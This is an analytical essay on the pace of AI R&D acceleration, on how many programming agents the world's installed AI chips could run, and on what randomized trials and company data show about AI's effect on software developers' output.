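Recent forecasts mostly underestimated the speed of AI progress. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, which presented a pilot forecasting study, METR wrote that AI agents might match human researchers on difficult months-long projects in under a decade if trends held. A marked acceleration at Anthropic would have surprised METR, because improvements get harder to find and progress depends heavily on growing compute. Most staff who worked on the assessment changed their minds after seeing the internal data. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15× to 1.3× in 2026, according to thezvi.

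Earlier estimates of the speed-up from AI were also modest. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from shortly before the Mythos announcement, estimated that AI sped up research engineering by about 1.4× at the start of 2026 and by about 1.6× at OpenAI and Anthropic a few months later. Engineering is only one part of research, so the speed-up in overall progress should have been smaller. Compared with these estimates, METR's figure of 2× for overall progress in October is a large increase in half a year, even allowing for the difference in methods.

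Thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data and projected that AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Thezvi thinks the present pace is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a widely discussed 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress. Davidson and Houlden calculate that the scenario's median forecast implies about six years of progress in eight months once AI can automate coding, and their own model gives roughly a 20% chance of even faster progress.

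Extrapolating to full automation assumes that the last parts of research will be as easy to automate as the first. METR found no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, which supports the faster forecasts. But METR has little confidence in that finding because it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it got more detailed information. Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public report.

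### What would feel sudden

Doubling the pace of progress doesn't cause a sudden jump in ability. The best model is no better on the day the pace doubles than it was the day before. Progress then gains one month on the old trend every month, so getting a year ahead takes a year. Eth and Davidson stress that even the explosion they describe needs only ordinary improvements that come faster and faster, not a sudden leap.

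Faster progress still gives an employer less time to react. In the hypothetical programming job described earlier, the AI needed three years to raise its weakest skill from 70 to 100, the level at which it could do the whole job. The table shows how long that would take at a faster pace.

| Pace compared with before | Time to complete three years of progress | Lead over the old trend after one year |
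|---|---|---|
| 1× | 36 months | none |
| 2× | 18 months | 1 year |
| 3× | 12 months | 2 years |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 9 years |

At 2×, an employer that sets its staffing once a year would still be able to adjust at least once while AI was taking over the other parts of the job. At 3×, the change could happen between two annual budgets. At 10×, a company could hire a team in January for work that AI could do entirely by late April. Even 2× may be too fast for someone planning a career or a four-year degree.

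Davidson and Houlden's model comes closest to the last row with its 20% chance of ten years' progress in one year. This estimate applies only after AI has taken over all the research at a company, and only if people don't slow it down. The chance of such a year before any given date is lower than 20%, because full automation might not have happened by then. But the simulation leaves out new chips, which would speed up progress.

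The pace of research could change abruptly as AI comes close to doing all of it. Suppose a research project consists of steps that must follow one another, and AI does its steps in almost no time. If AI can do half the work, the project goes twice as fast. At 90% it goes ten times as fast, and at 95% twenty times, so the last few percentage points add far more speed than the first fifty. AI's uneven skills therefore limit the automation of research just as they limit the automation of programming. Waiting for experiments counts as work that AI can't do instantly, so a company with slow experiments might never get near a tenfold speedup.

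Companies can also turn steady progress into a jump by delaying releases. If progress were twice as fast as before, and a company that normally releases each model immediately held the next one back for six months, its customers would receive a year's worth of progress at the old rate all at once.

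## How much programming existing chips could do

A model that could do a programmer's whole job would still need chips to run on, and in the scenario those chips are already installed. The number of AI agents they could run at once is

agents running = (chips × operations per second × utilization × share given to coding) ÷ (operations per token × tokens per second per agent)

An agent is one continuous session of a model working on a task. Utilization is the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that goes into useful work. The first bracket is the number of useful operations per second available for coding, and the second is the number one agent uses.

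This estimate assumes, in round numbers, 20 million chips like Nvidia's H100, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. They run at 30% utilization, and 10% of that computing goes to coding. The model has 100 billion active parameters and needs about two operations per parameter for each token, or 2 × 10¹¹. Each agent produces 100 tokens a second.

(20 million × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 0.1) ÷ (2 × 10¹¹ × 100) = 30 million agents

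That is about 17 agents for each of the 1.8 million programmers and developers in the US.

### Better inputs for late 2026

Epoch AI measures the world's stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents. Its *AI Chip Sales* explains that each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations is divided by the H100's. Epoch AI estimates that companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but that only about 16 million were running, because installation takes about three months.

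A rough check supports the lower number. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together used about 3.5 million in December 2025. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the three companies' share of the world's AI compute in 2025 at 20–30%, which implies a world total of 12 to 18 million. Li calculates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the stock grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At that pace, about 40 million should be running by December 2026.

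An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 8-bit numbers, which companies now widely use to run models. The 10¹⁵ in the first calculation is the chip's speed with 16-bit numbers.

Utilization is harder to estimate because nobody publishes a figure for the world's chips. When Epoch AI checked its model of inference speed against a real system running Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, the system reached about half the predicted speed. Halving the 30% to 15% is a guess based loosely on that result.

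We can start by assuming that coding gets all the compute the leading companies use to serve customers. These companies have about a quarter of the world's AI compute, and OpenAI split its own roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025. If the others did the same, their inference uses about 12.5% of the world's total. Coding now gets only part of that, so this estimate assumes that it takes over the compute now used for other customers.

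| Input | Round number | Late 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents running | 20 million | 40 million | Epoch AI, extrapolated from 2025 |
| Operations per second | 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 8-bit specification |
| Utilization | 30% | 15% | Guess, after one test by Epoch AI |
| Share given to coding | 10% | 12.5% | All inference at three leading companies |
| Operations per token | 2 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10¹¹ | Kept, since companies don't disclose it |
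| Tokens per second per agent | 100 | 100 | Kept |

The result is 75 million agents, or 15 per H100-equivalent. Other methods have given similar numbers per chip. Todd thinks an H100 can run about ten workers at the level of GPT-5. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 7 million digital workers, by comparing the tokens that AI processes with those a person gets through in a day of reading, thinking and writing. Dividing by the half of OpenAI's chips that served customers gives roughly eight workers per chip. Milkweed's *Compute as People* more cautiously allows half an hour of H100 time for an hour of expert labor, or two workers per chip. The last two estimates count only tasks that models can already do.

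Because the formula only multiplies and divides, a tenfold change in any input changes the answer tenfold. But some inputs have much less room to improve than others.

| Input | Agents if it is ten times less favorable | Agents if it is ten times more favorable | What the favorable change requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 7.5 million | 750 million | About 2.4 years of growth at 2.6× a year |
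| Utilization | 7.5 million | 500 million, at the limit of 100% | Better software for serving models |
| Share given to coding | 7.5 million | 600 million, at the limit of 100% | Ending every other use of AI chips |
| Operations per token | 7.5 million | 750 million | A smaller or more efficient model |
| Tokens per second per agent | 7.5 million | 750 million | An agent that does the same work with a tenth of the text |

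If the last two inputs were each ten times worse, the chips could run only 750,000 agents, fewer than half the number of US programmers. Inputs that bad are plausible for a very large model that reasons at length.

### Why memory matters more than arithmetic

The formula treats a chip as a machine for doing arithmetic, but a chip that serves a language model spends much of its time fetching data. To produce a token, it has to read the model's active parameters from memory. At one byte each, 100 billion parameters take up 100 gigabytes. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, enough for 33 passes through the parameters. If it served a single agent, it would do about 6.7 × 10¹² operations a second, or 0.3% of its peak. (Several chips would have to share a model this big, but the proportion stays the same.)

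Operators get around this by serving many agents with each pass. They would need to serve about 45 at a time to reach the 15% in the table. But each agent has a context, which is the code, instructions and earlier results it is working with. The chip keeps a processed copy of the context, called the cache, and reads it for each new token. The cache takes up space in the same memory as the parameters, so fewer agents fit when their contexts are longer.

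Programming agents have very long contexts. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that more than 85% of the tokens agents use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, come from cached prompts. These tokens cost far less than new ones but still occupy memory. They also make data centers harder to run. SemiAnalysis describes how operators have to send each conversation to the machine that holds its cache, and move some of the cache to slower storage when memory runs out.

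Li's index of inference capacity, described in the Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), takes this into account. The index is based on an imagined agent that has 262,000 tokens in its cache and adds about 1,000 with each request. By this measure, the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Most of the difference comes from Nvidia's newest chips. One GB300 can do eight times as much of this work as an H200, the H100's successor with more memory. The next generation should add only another factor of 2.2, so Li expects slower growth.

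Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, base their estimate on memory supply instead of arithmetic capacity. They calculated how many GB300-class chips could be supplied with the high-bandwidth memory that manufacturers should ship from 2025 through 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can serve. This gives 33 to 171 million agents using the most capable models. Because agents can work all 168 hours of the week instead of 40, they could work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees.

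Those totals include a year's worth of chips that don't exist yet and assume that every chip runs agents. If capacity triples in 2027, about a third of the capacity at the end of that year will already be in place at the end of 2026, enough to run 11 to 57 million agents. If an eighth of that is used for coding, it could run 1.4 to 7.1 million agents, between a fiftieth and a tenth of what the arithmetic formula gives. Those agents could work as many hours as roughly 6 to 30 million full-time programmers.

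This estimate is better because it starts from the part that is scarce. In 2025, according to Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor. By this estimate, the installed chips could cover the hours of every US programmer several times over. There are a few tens of millions of programmers worldwide, so the high end of the estimate is about enough to cover all their hours and the low end falls well short.

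Some estimates fall outside even this range. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, gives a low estimate of 6.8 million digital employees if all the world's AI compute were used. An eighth of that is about 850,000. At the high end, Li and Bye calculate that the chips shipped through 2027 could run 1.9 billion agents if they used DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model that needs much less compute. The choice of model thus changes the answer by a factor of 11 to 58. If a discovery made a model that needs that little compute as good as the best ones, hardware would hardly be a constraint.

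### From agents to programmers

An hour of an agent's time isn't an hour of a programmer's work. A programmer-equivalent is the inference compute needed to do one programmer's work at the same quality, and the number available depends on how fast the agents work and how often they fail:

programmer-equivalents = agents × 4.2 × speed ÷ attempts per success

The 4.2 comes from agents running all 168 hours of the week, while a programmer works 40. Speed is how many hours of a programmer's work an agent does in an hour. If half of all attempts succeed and somebody can tell which ones, each success takes two attempts on average. Four million agents working at human speed would do the work of 8.4 million programmers, and at five times human speed they would do the work of 42 million. At a success rate of 10%, each success takes ten attempts on average, and adding chips doesn't help with work the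 model always gets wrong.

Someone also has to check which attempts succeeded. If reviewing an hour's worth of finished work takes a person six minutes, the 1.8 million US programmers can check the output of at most 18 million programmer-equivalents, however many chips there are. Review can take much longer. Tunguz, an investor writing about OpenAI's figures, reports that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed someone to intervene. A 40-fold increase in spending on compute had produced three times the hours of work.

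The quality condition is harder to meet. *Our latest work* reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work in November 2026, and that none met its standard for an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The calculations above therefore apply only to programming tasks that models can already do, or to a future model that can do the rest with about the same compute.

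### The falling price of the same work

A better model may need far more compute, at least at first, so it matters how quickly a given level of ability gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates this using price lists from April 2024 to November 2025. It multiplies each model's price per token by the number of tokens the model used on a benchmark, so the extra tokens used in lengthy reasoning are counted. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of reaching the same score fell by an estimated factor of 5 to 10 per year.

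Part of that came from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. To limit the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which any company can download and host, so competition keeps their price close to cost. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, about 1.3× a year. That left about 3× a year, which they attribute to algorithms in a broad sense that includes better data and distillation. For the science questions in the study, the figure is 3.22×, and Tadepalli gives it a 90% interval of 1.54× to 6.75×.

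The same calculation wasn't possible for programming because the programming benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, had only 21 price points, almost all for closed models. The overall fall in price looked similar, but the margins of error were much wider.

Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives a more recent figure, a fall of 47% a quarter since 2023, averaged over five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. That compounds to about 13× a year (1 ÷ 0.53⁴ ≈ 12.7). An earlier Epoch AI analysis found rates from 9× to 900× a year, depending on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues think such estimates came out higher partly because they used the price per token and included the unusually fast changes of 2023. All of these rates include the effects of hardware and competition as well as software.

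If efficiency triples each year, the same chips can run three times as many copies of a model with fixed ability after one year. But customers move to more capable models, and Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the best models rose between 3× and 18× a year, because the models got bigger and reasoned for longer. If the first model able to do whole programming jobs costs five times as much to run as today's best, the estimate of 1.4 to 7.1 million agents falls to between 280,000 and 1.4 million. At 3× a year, efficiency gains would make up the difference in about a year and a half (ln 5 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 1.46).

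### When an agent costs more than a person

Agents are already very cheap on short tasks. Redwood Research estimates that the best models do tasks at their 50% time horizon, the length at which they succeed half the time, for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as the tasks have got longer. If so, AI bills are growing mostly because the jobs are bigger.

On hard problems, a person can be better value than an agent. METR (2026) proposed measuring this with the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, but the measure assumes that the agent's progress levels off sooner, so the person is better value above it.

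METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, where each 1% speed-up had taken people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labor. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of experiments, and had them start from the March 2026 record. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no speed-up that held up in a second test. Opus 4.8 did best, making training about 1.5% faster, with an expenditure horizon of $3,300. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, with a horizon of $2,300. METR estimates that all the human work on the contest cost about $250,000.

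The dollar figures are uncertain. If a 1% gain costs people $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 drops to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its setup wasted many of them. The contest is also unusually hard for an agent because people had already found the easy improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR tested none of the models released that summer, such as Fable 5 and Opus 5.

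The shape of the curves matters more for the scenario than the exact sums. Even if an agent beats a person with $1,000, two agents with $1,000 each may not do twice as well. METR compares this to apple picking. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks them quickly, leaving nothing for a second agent of the same height. Similarly, a million copies of a model that lacks some skill will all lack it. The number of programmer-equivalents is therefore an upper limit, and it may be far too high for a single difficult project. It is less misleading for ordinary programming, which is spread over a great many projects, each with some work the agents can do.

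### How fast a gain could reach the chips

A better way of running an existing model can spread across a company's servers in days through a software update, allowing each chip to serve more agents. Examples include storing the model's numbers with fewer bits and having a small model draft text for the large one to check.

Byrnes expects such gains to run out, and estimates in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that they might be worth 20× over a careless first version, but only about 3× many months later, when the easy ones are gone. In the calculation above, utilization can rise from 15% to at most 100%, less than a sevenfold gain.

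A better training method improves the models customers use only after the next training run, safety tests and a release. The training run also occupies chips that could have served customers. Once it is over, a company that splits its chips evenly between research and inference could at most double its inference capacity by stopping all research, which would help its rivals.

The three companies could add capacity by renting chips from others, since they used less than a third of the world's supply in 2025. But the other chips are already in use for work such as running other companies' language models, recommendation systems and image generators, and some are older hardware that handles long contexts badly. Chips take about three months to install after delivery.

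Mass replacement would happen fastest if a model were already good enough to do programmers' work but too expensive to run widely. An improvement in inference could then multiply the number of copies almost immediately. A discovery in training would take at least a few months to have an effect, although the public might not know about it until the resulting model was released.

### DeepSeek and the demand for chips

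In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on its V3 model. V3 had matched or beaten Meta's Llama 3 405B with about a tenth of the training compute used for comparable models. Many commentators concluded that AI companies would need fewer chips, and on January 27 Nvidia's shares fell 17%. If the commentators had been right, a large gain in efficiency would leave idle chips that could do other work, such as programming.

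Epoch AI argued at the time that the opposite was more likely. Others had made the same prediction by citing the Jevons paradox, the idea that people use more of a resource once they can use it more efficiently. Epoch AI considered this argument weak, because most studies of modern energy use find that efficiency reduces consumption. The effect on chips depends on how much more AI work customers buy when the price falls. If the work becomes ten times cheaper and they buy five times as much, half the chips are freed, but if they buy twenty times as much, the industry needs twice as many.

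Epoch AI gave two reasons to expect the stronger response. DeepSeek's main innovations should also improve the largest models, which makes big training runs more worthwhile. And AI can substitute for labor, and the world spends far more on labor than on computers. But Epoch AI conceded that demand can reach a limit. Computing's share of the US economy grew to about 1% by 2000 and then shrank, partly because few people need a second phone. If AI stopped improving at the level of a good chatbot, efficiency gains would eventually free up chips.

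So far, growth in demand for computing has easily outweighed any savings from efficiency. Investment in computing infrastructure rose from 0.7% to 1.4% of US GDP by early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. TrendForce (2026) expected the nine largest cloud companies to increase their capital spending by 79% that year. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. In March 2026 Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, discussed why an H100, by then an old chip, was worth more than it had been three years earlier. The chips that DeepSeek's methods were supposed to make unnecessary are plainly in use, though this evidence doesn't isolate the effect of those methods, because models also became much more useful in the meantime.

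Companies using programming agents would have to outbid those uses, and they probably could. By Todd's estimate, an H100 rents for about $2 an hour and can run ten AI workers, so each costs 20 cents an hour, while a typical US office worker costs about $50. Rents had been falling by around 30% a year until they rose 30% in four months in early 2026, and a rush to deploy AI programmers would push them up further. Even if rents rose tenfold, each AI worker would cost $2 an hour, or $10 at Milkweed's two workers per chip. Scarce chips would limit how many programmers AI could replace at first, but higher rents would do little to protect programmers whose work agents can do well.

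## What AI has done to programmers' output

A model can do well on tests and have plenty of chips to run on without adding much to how much software programmers finish. The most direct way to measure its effect is a randomized trial, in which chance decides who may use AI. Otherwise, the programmers who use it might be keener or better than those who don't.

Early trials mostly found gains. In one, freelancers finished a simple web server 56% faster with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that completes code as the programmer types. They guessed that it saved them about 35%, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) reports that Google engineers who used AI on a coding task were about 21% faster than those who did the same task without it.

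*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combined the largest early company trials, which covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company. Developers using Copilot completed 26% more tasks, but the standard error was 10.3 points, so the true gain could easily have been anywhere from 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers gained more. The experiments took place in 2022 and 2023, when Copilot ran on GPT-3.5 (InfoQ, 2024), so they are weak evidence about the tools of 2026.

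METR's first trial is also out of date, though people still cite it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Because the tasks were fixed before this assignment, nobody could look more productive by writing longer code or splitting a job into pieces.

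The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. They knew their projects very well. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict standards. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not hold in other settings or for later models.

### When programmers won't work without AI

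METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. In February 2026, it reported that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more) (METR, 2026). Both intervals include zero.

The true time savings were probably larger, because the people and tasks that AI helped most were missing from the study. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to decline.

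One developer in the trial avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only 2 hours with AI. Suppose a developer has two tasks like that, and eight more that take 2 hours by hand and 1.8 hours with AI. All ten take 56 hours by hand and 18.4 hours with AI, a saving of 67%. If the developer submits only the eight small tasks, the measured saving is 10%. METR thinks the problem affects a minority of tasks, but a minority of tasks can account for most of the saving, as here.

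Developers also worked on other things while an agent was busy, so they couldn't easily say how long a task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

A much larger trial in August 2026 avoided some of these problems. *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett et al., 2026) randomly assigned 6,806 employees of an Indian IT company to no AI, a weaker model, or a choice of models that included a stronger one. The company switched off everyone's usual AI tools, and participants learned their group only when they logged in, so they couldn't use it to decide whether to attend. Each had seven hours for 14 programming tasks. Half the tasks gave the requirements as a precise specification and half as an interview with someone non-technical, which is closer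 to how many real projects begin.

The trial's registry entry contains no results yet. They may understate what AI can do with ordinary work, because the researchers excluded any task that the best model solved on its first attempt. A one-day test also can't show whether a company ships more software with AI.

### From code to finished software

Records of everyday work cover far more people than trials do. Most of them count pull requests, which are proposed changes that somebody reviews before they are merged into the shared code. At Microsoft, Murphy-Hill (2026) and two co-authors followed tens of thousands of engineers as the company introduced coding agents in early 2026. Engineers who adopted the agents merged roughly 24% more pull requests. A University of Chicago study described by LeadDev found that companies that made Cursor's agent their default merged 39% more, with no significant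 rise in the share of changes that soon had to be undone. However, the study compared 24 companies with only eight others.

Neither figure shows that customers got more software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's code, through to release. It compared each new AI user with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, because many current developers who seemed not to use AI might have been using it privately. The table gives the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

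| Measure of output | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

AI has greatly increased the number of lines of code programmers produce, but its effect on releases has been smaller, though still useful. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. More new apps appeared, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any marketplace. Either many of the extra apps weren't much good or users hadn't found them yet. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which is a large part of programmers' work.

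Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard found a similar pattern at more than 700 companies, using records that run to March 2026. After the companies introduced agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. There was no statistically significant change in the rate at which the companies finished planned tasks and features, or in the size or complexity of those tasks.

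Much of the extra code seems to have stalled in review. The average time from submitting a pull request to merging it grew by 49%, and the share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled. Most companies had some AI review tool by then, but people still wrote about 77% of the review comments.

These company averages are much lower than the GitHub figures partly because they cover everyone at a company, including people who hardly used the agents. A finding of no significant change also doesn't rule out a small gain.

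### The bottleneck

Faster coding can add so little for the same reason that partly automated research stays slow: the rest of the work still takes time. Suppose coding takes a share β of a programmer's time and AI makes it s times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. If each finished piece of software still needs the same mix of work, output rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − β + β/s)

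| Share of the job that is coding | Coding 2× as fast | Coding 10× as fast | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2× | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| 50% | 1.3× | 1.8× | 2× |
| 80% | 1.7× | 3.6× | 5× |

If coding is half the job and AI makes it take no time, output at most doubles. Once models make coding ten times as fast, any further jump in coding speed adds very little. The limit is lower if AI also makes the rest of the job longer, for example by adding review. If coding took no time and everything else took 20% longer, the programmer in the middle row would get 1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.7 times as much done.

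The formula assumes that people can't usefully change the mix of work. But when code is quick to produce, a programmer might try five rough versions of a feature because that is easier than planning one carefully, and could then exceed the formula's limit.

### Eight times the code

The largest figures come from AI companies, which get new models first and whose staff are keen to use them. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the amount of code each engineer merged per day was flat from 2021 to 2024. By the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times as high, and Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic too.

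According to Every, an OpenAI infrastructure team's pull requests rose five- to tenfold in a year. The team also had more trouble with late data and dashboards that wouldn't load. Some of the code came from staff outside engineering, who often couldn't help when it broke because they didn't fully understand it.

Line counts don't distinguish a tedious renaming job from a subtle repair. To estimate effort better, Epoch AI looked at the public code for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer without AI would have needed for each merged pull request. Epoch AI then added up the estimates for each day on which one of the 41 core contributors worked.

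| Quarter | Working days in the data | Days with at least 12 hours' worth of work | Days with at least 24 hours' worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

AI judges estimated that the share of days with more than 24 hours' worth of human work rose from about 2% to about 8% in a year. The 2% comes from only two working days, and nearly all the growth happened after the end of 2025. The judges agreed well on which changes were harder but poorly on how many hours they would take a person. For the median pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Even in the last quarter, about three-quarters of the days held less than 12 hours' worth of work.

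How much more research does eight times the code produce? Kwa, a METR researcher who also worked on the Codex study, tried to work it out with a standard economic model. Researchers divide their time between coding and everything else in whatever way gets the most research done. AI doesn't help with anything except coding, and a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. In the simplest version, if code output grows by a factor of M and coding used to take a share β of the time, research output grows by

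U = M^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Kwa's 50% for β is a guess, roughly the median of what people told him was reasonable. With β at 30%, the result would be 1.9×.

The answer is above the limit of 2× because researchers in the model can change their mix of work. If every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, the other work would have kept total code from more than doubling. Code grew eightfold, so researchers must have chosen to write much more of it for each hour of thinking, and if they chose sensibly, the extra code was worth having.

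How well code substitutes for other work makes little difference. Economists measure substitutability with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero for things that are useful only together, like left and right shoes, and high for things that can easily replace each other, like butter and margarine.

| Elasticity | How much faster coding must have become | Share of time now spent coding | Research output |
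|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114× | 3.5% | 2.6× |
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.8× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.9× |

Kwa considers the top row implausible because Anthropic's researchers surely spend more than 3.5% of their time coding. But Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of only 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it. With that value, Kwa's formulas imply that coding would have to be about 270 times as fast. Possible explanations for such a high figure are that the two elasticities aren't quite the same, that Anthropic isn't a typical software producer, and that many of the new lines of code are worth much less than the old ones.

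This is the weakest point in the argument. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers using AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a comparable task. If AI code is 1.83 times as long, near the middle of that range, Anthropic's useful code has grown only 4.4-fold. With that growth, a version of the model in which AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code gives a gain of 1.8× to 2.1×.

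Nate Rush, one of the METR colleagues who disagree, suggests that the code might be 1.5 times as long and that roughly half of it might have very little value. That leaves 8 / (1.5 × 2) ≈ 2.7 times as much useful code, and a research gain of about 1.6×. Rush accepts that a doubling is plausible but thinks Kwa changed his estimate too much because of one number. Kwa's best guess is about 2.5×. He points out that Anthropic's code output more than doubled between the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026, when AI was already writing most of it, so longer code probably can't explain that part of the rise.

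Kwa's argument shows that a large gain is compatible with the bottleneck, but it doesn't establish that research output doubled, because reasonable guesses about the value of the new code give results both above and below 2×. Research output is also different from the pace of AI progress, which METR later estimated had about doubled at Anthropic.

### Why the measures disagree

People's own estimates of how much AI helps them are mostly higher than what trials find. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions.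 METR could check the public work of two of them, and was confident that both were exaggerating.

Speed and value can differ even when everyone answers accurately. In an example from METR (2026), an engineer spends eight hours writing four documents and four pull requests, each of which takes an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request, so the engineer writes four documents and eight pull requests in a day.

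- The old day's work would now take 6 hours instead of 8, a gain of 33%.
- The new day's work would once have taken 12 hours instead of 8, a gain of 50%.
- If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, a gain of 41%.

The gap widens as AI gets better at some tasks than others. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the three gains are 67%, 200% and 124%. Windfall Trust's *Brief #11* reports that the philosopher Toby Ord criticized METR's assumptions about how to calculate value. The METR researchers agreed that they had simplified, but said that their main conclusion holds under broader assumptions.

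METR's first trial measured AI's effect on roughly the work developers would have done without it, because they chose their tasks before they knew whether they could use AI. Epoch AI's judges measured the work people did with AI, some of which they might not have done otherwise, so Epoch AI calls its result an upper bound on the time saved. An example from Anthropic shows how far off such a measure can be. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that almost eliminated one class of errors. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But Anthropic hadn't assigned anyone to spend four years on them, so the fixes were presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

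Benchmark scores can rise faster than any of these measures because benchmarks consist of tasks that a computer can grade. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speedup of about 3× in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52× in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×. But in this test the goal is given in advance, whereas Anthropic's staff have to set their own goals. In a March 2026 poll, they estimated that AI had raised their output about fourfold, and Anthropic thinks even that is somewhat too high.

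Studies of AI coding assistants are hard to combine because they measure productivity in so many ways. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 markers of productivity across this research, of which a typical study uses five. They conclude that the assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support a simple, universal answer.

### How far output has risen, and how smoothly

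The best estimate is that agents had raised finished output per programmer at ordinary software companies by 0% to 30% by early 2026. The lower end comes from the Harvard study and the upper end from GitHub releases. The gain at the leading AI companies is probably much larger, perhaps 1.5× to 2.5×, but nobody has measured it directly. All these figures are somewhat old. The records for ordinary companies stop in the spring, before the release of Fable 5 and Opus 5, so the gain may well be larger now.

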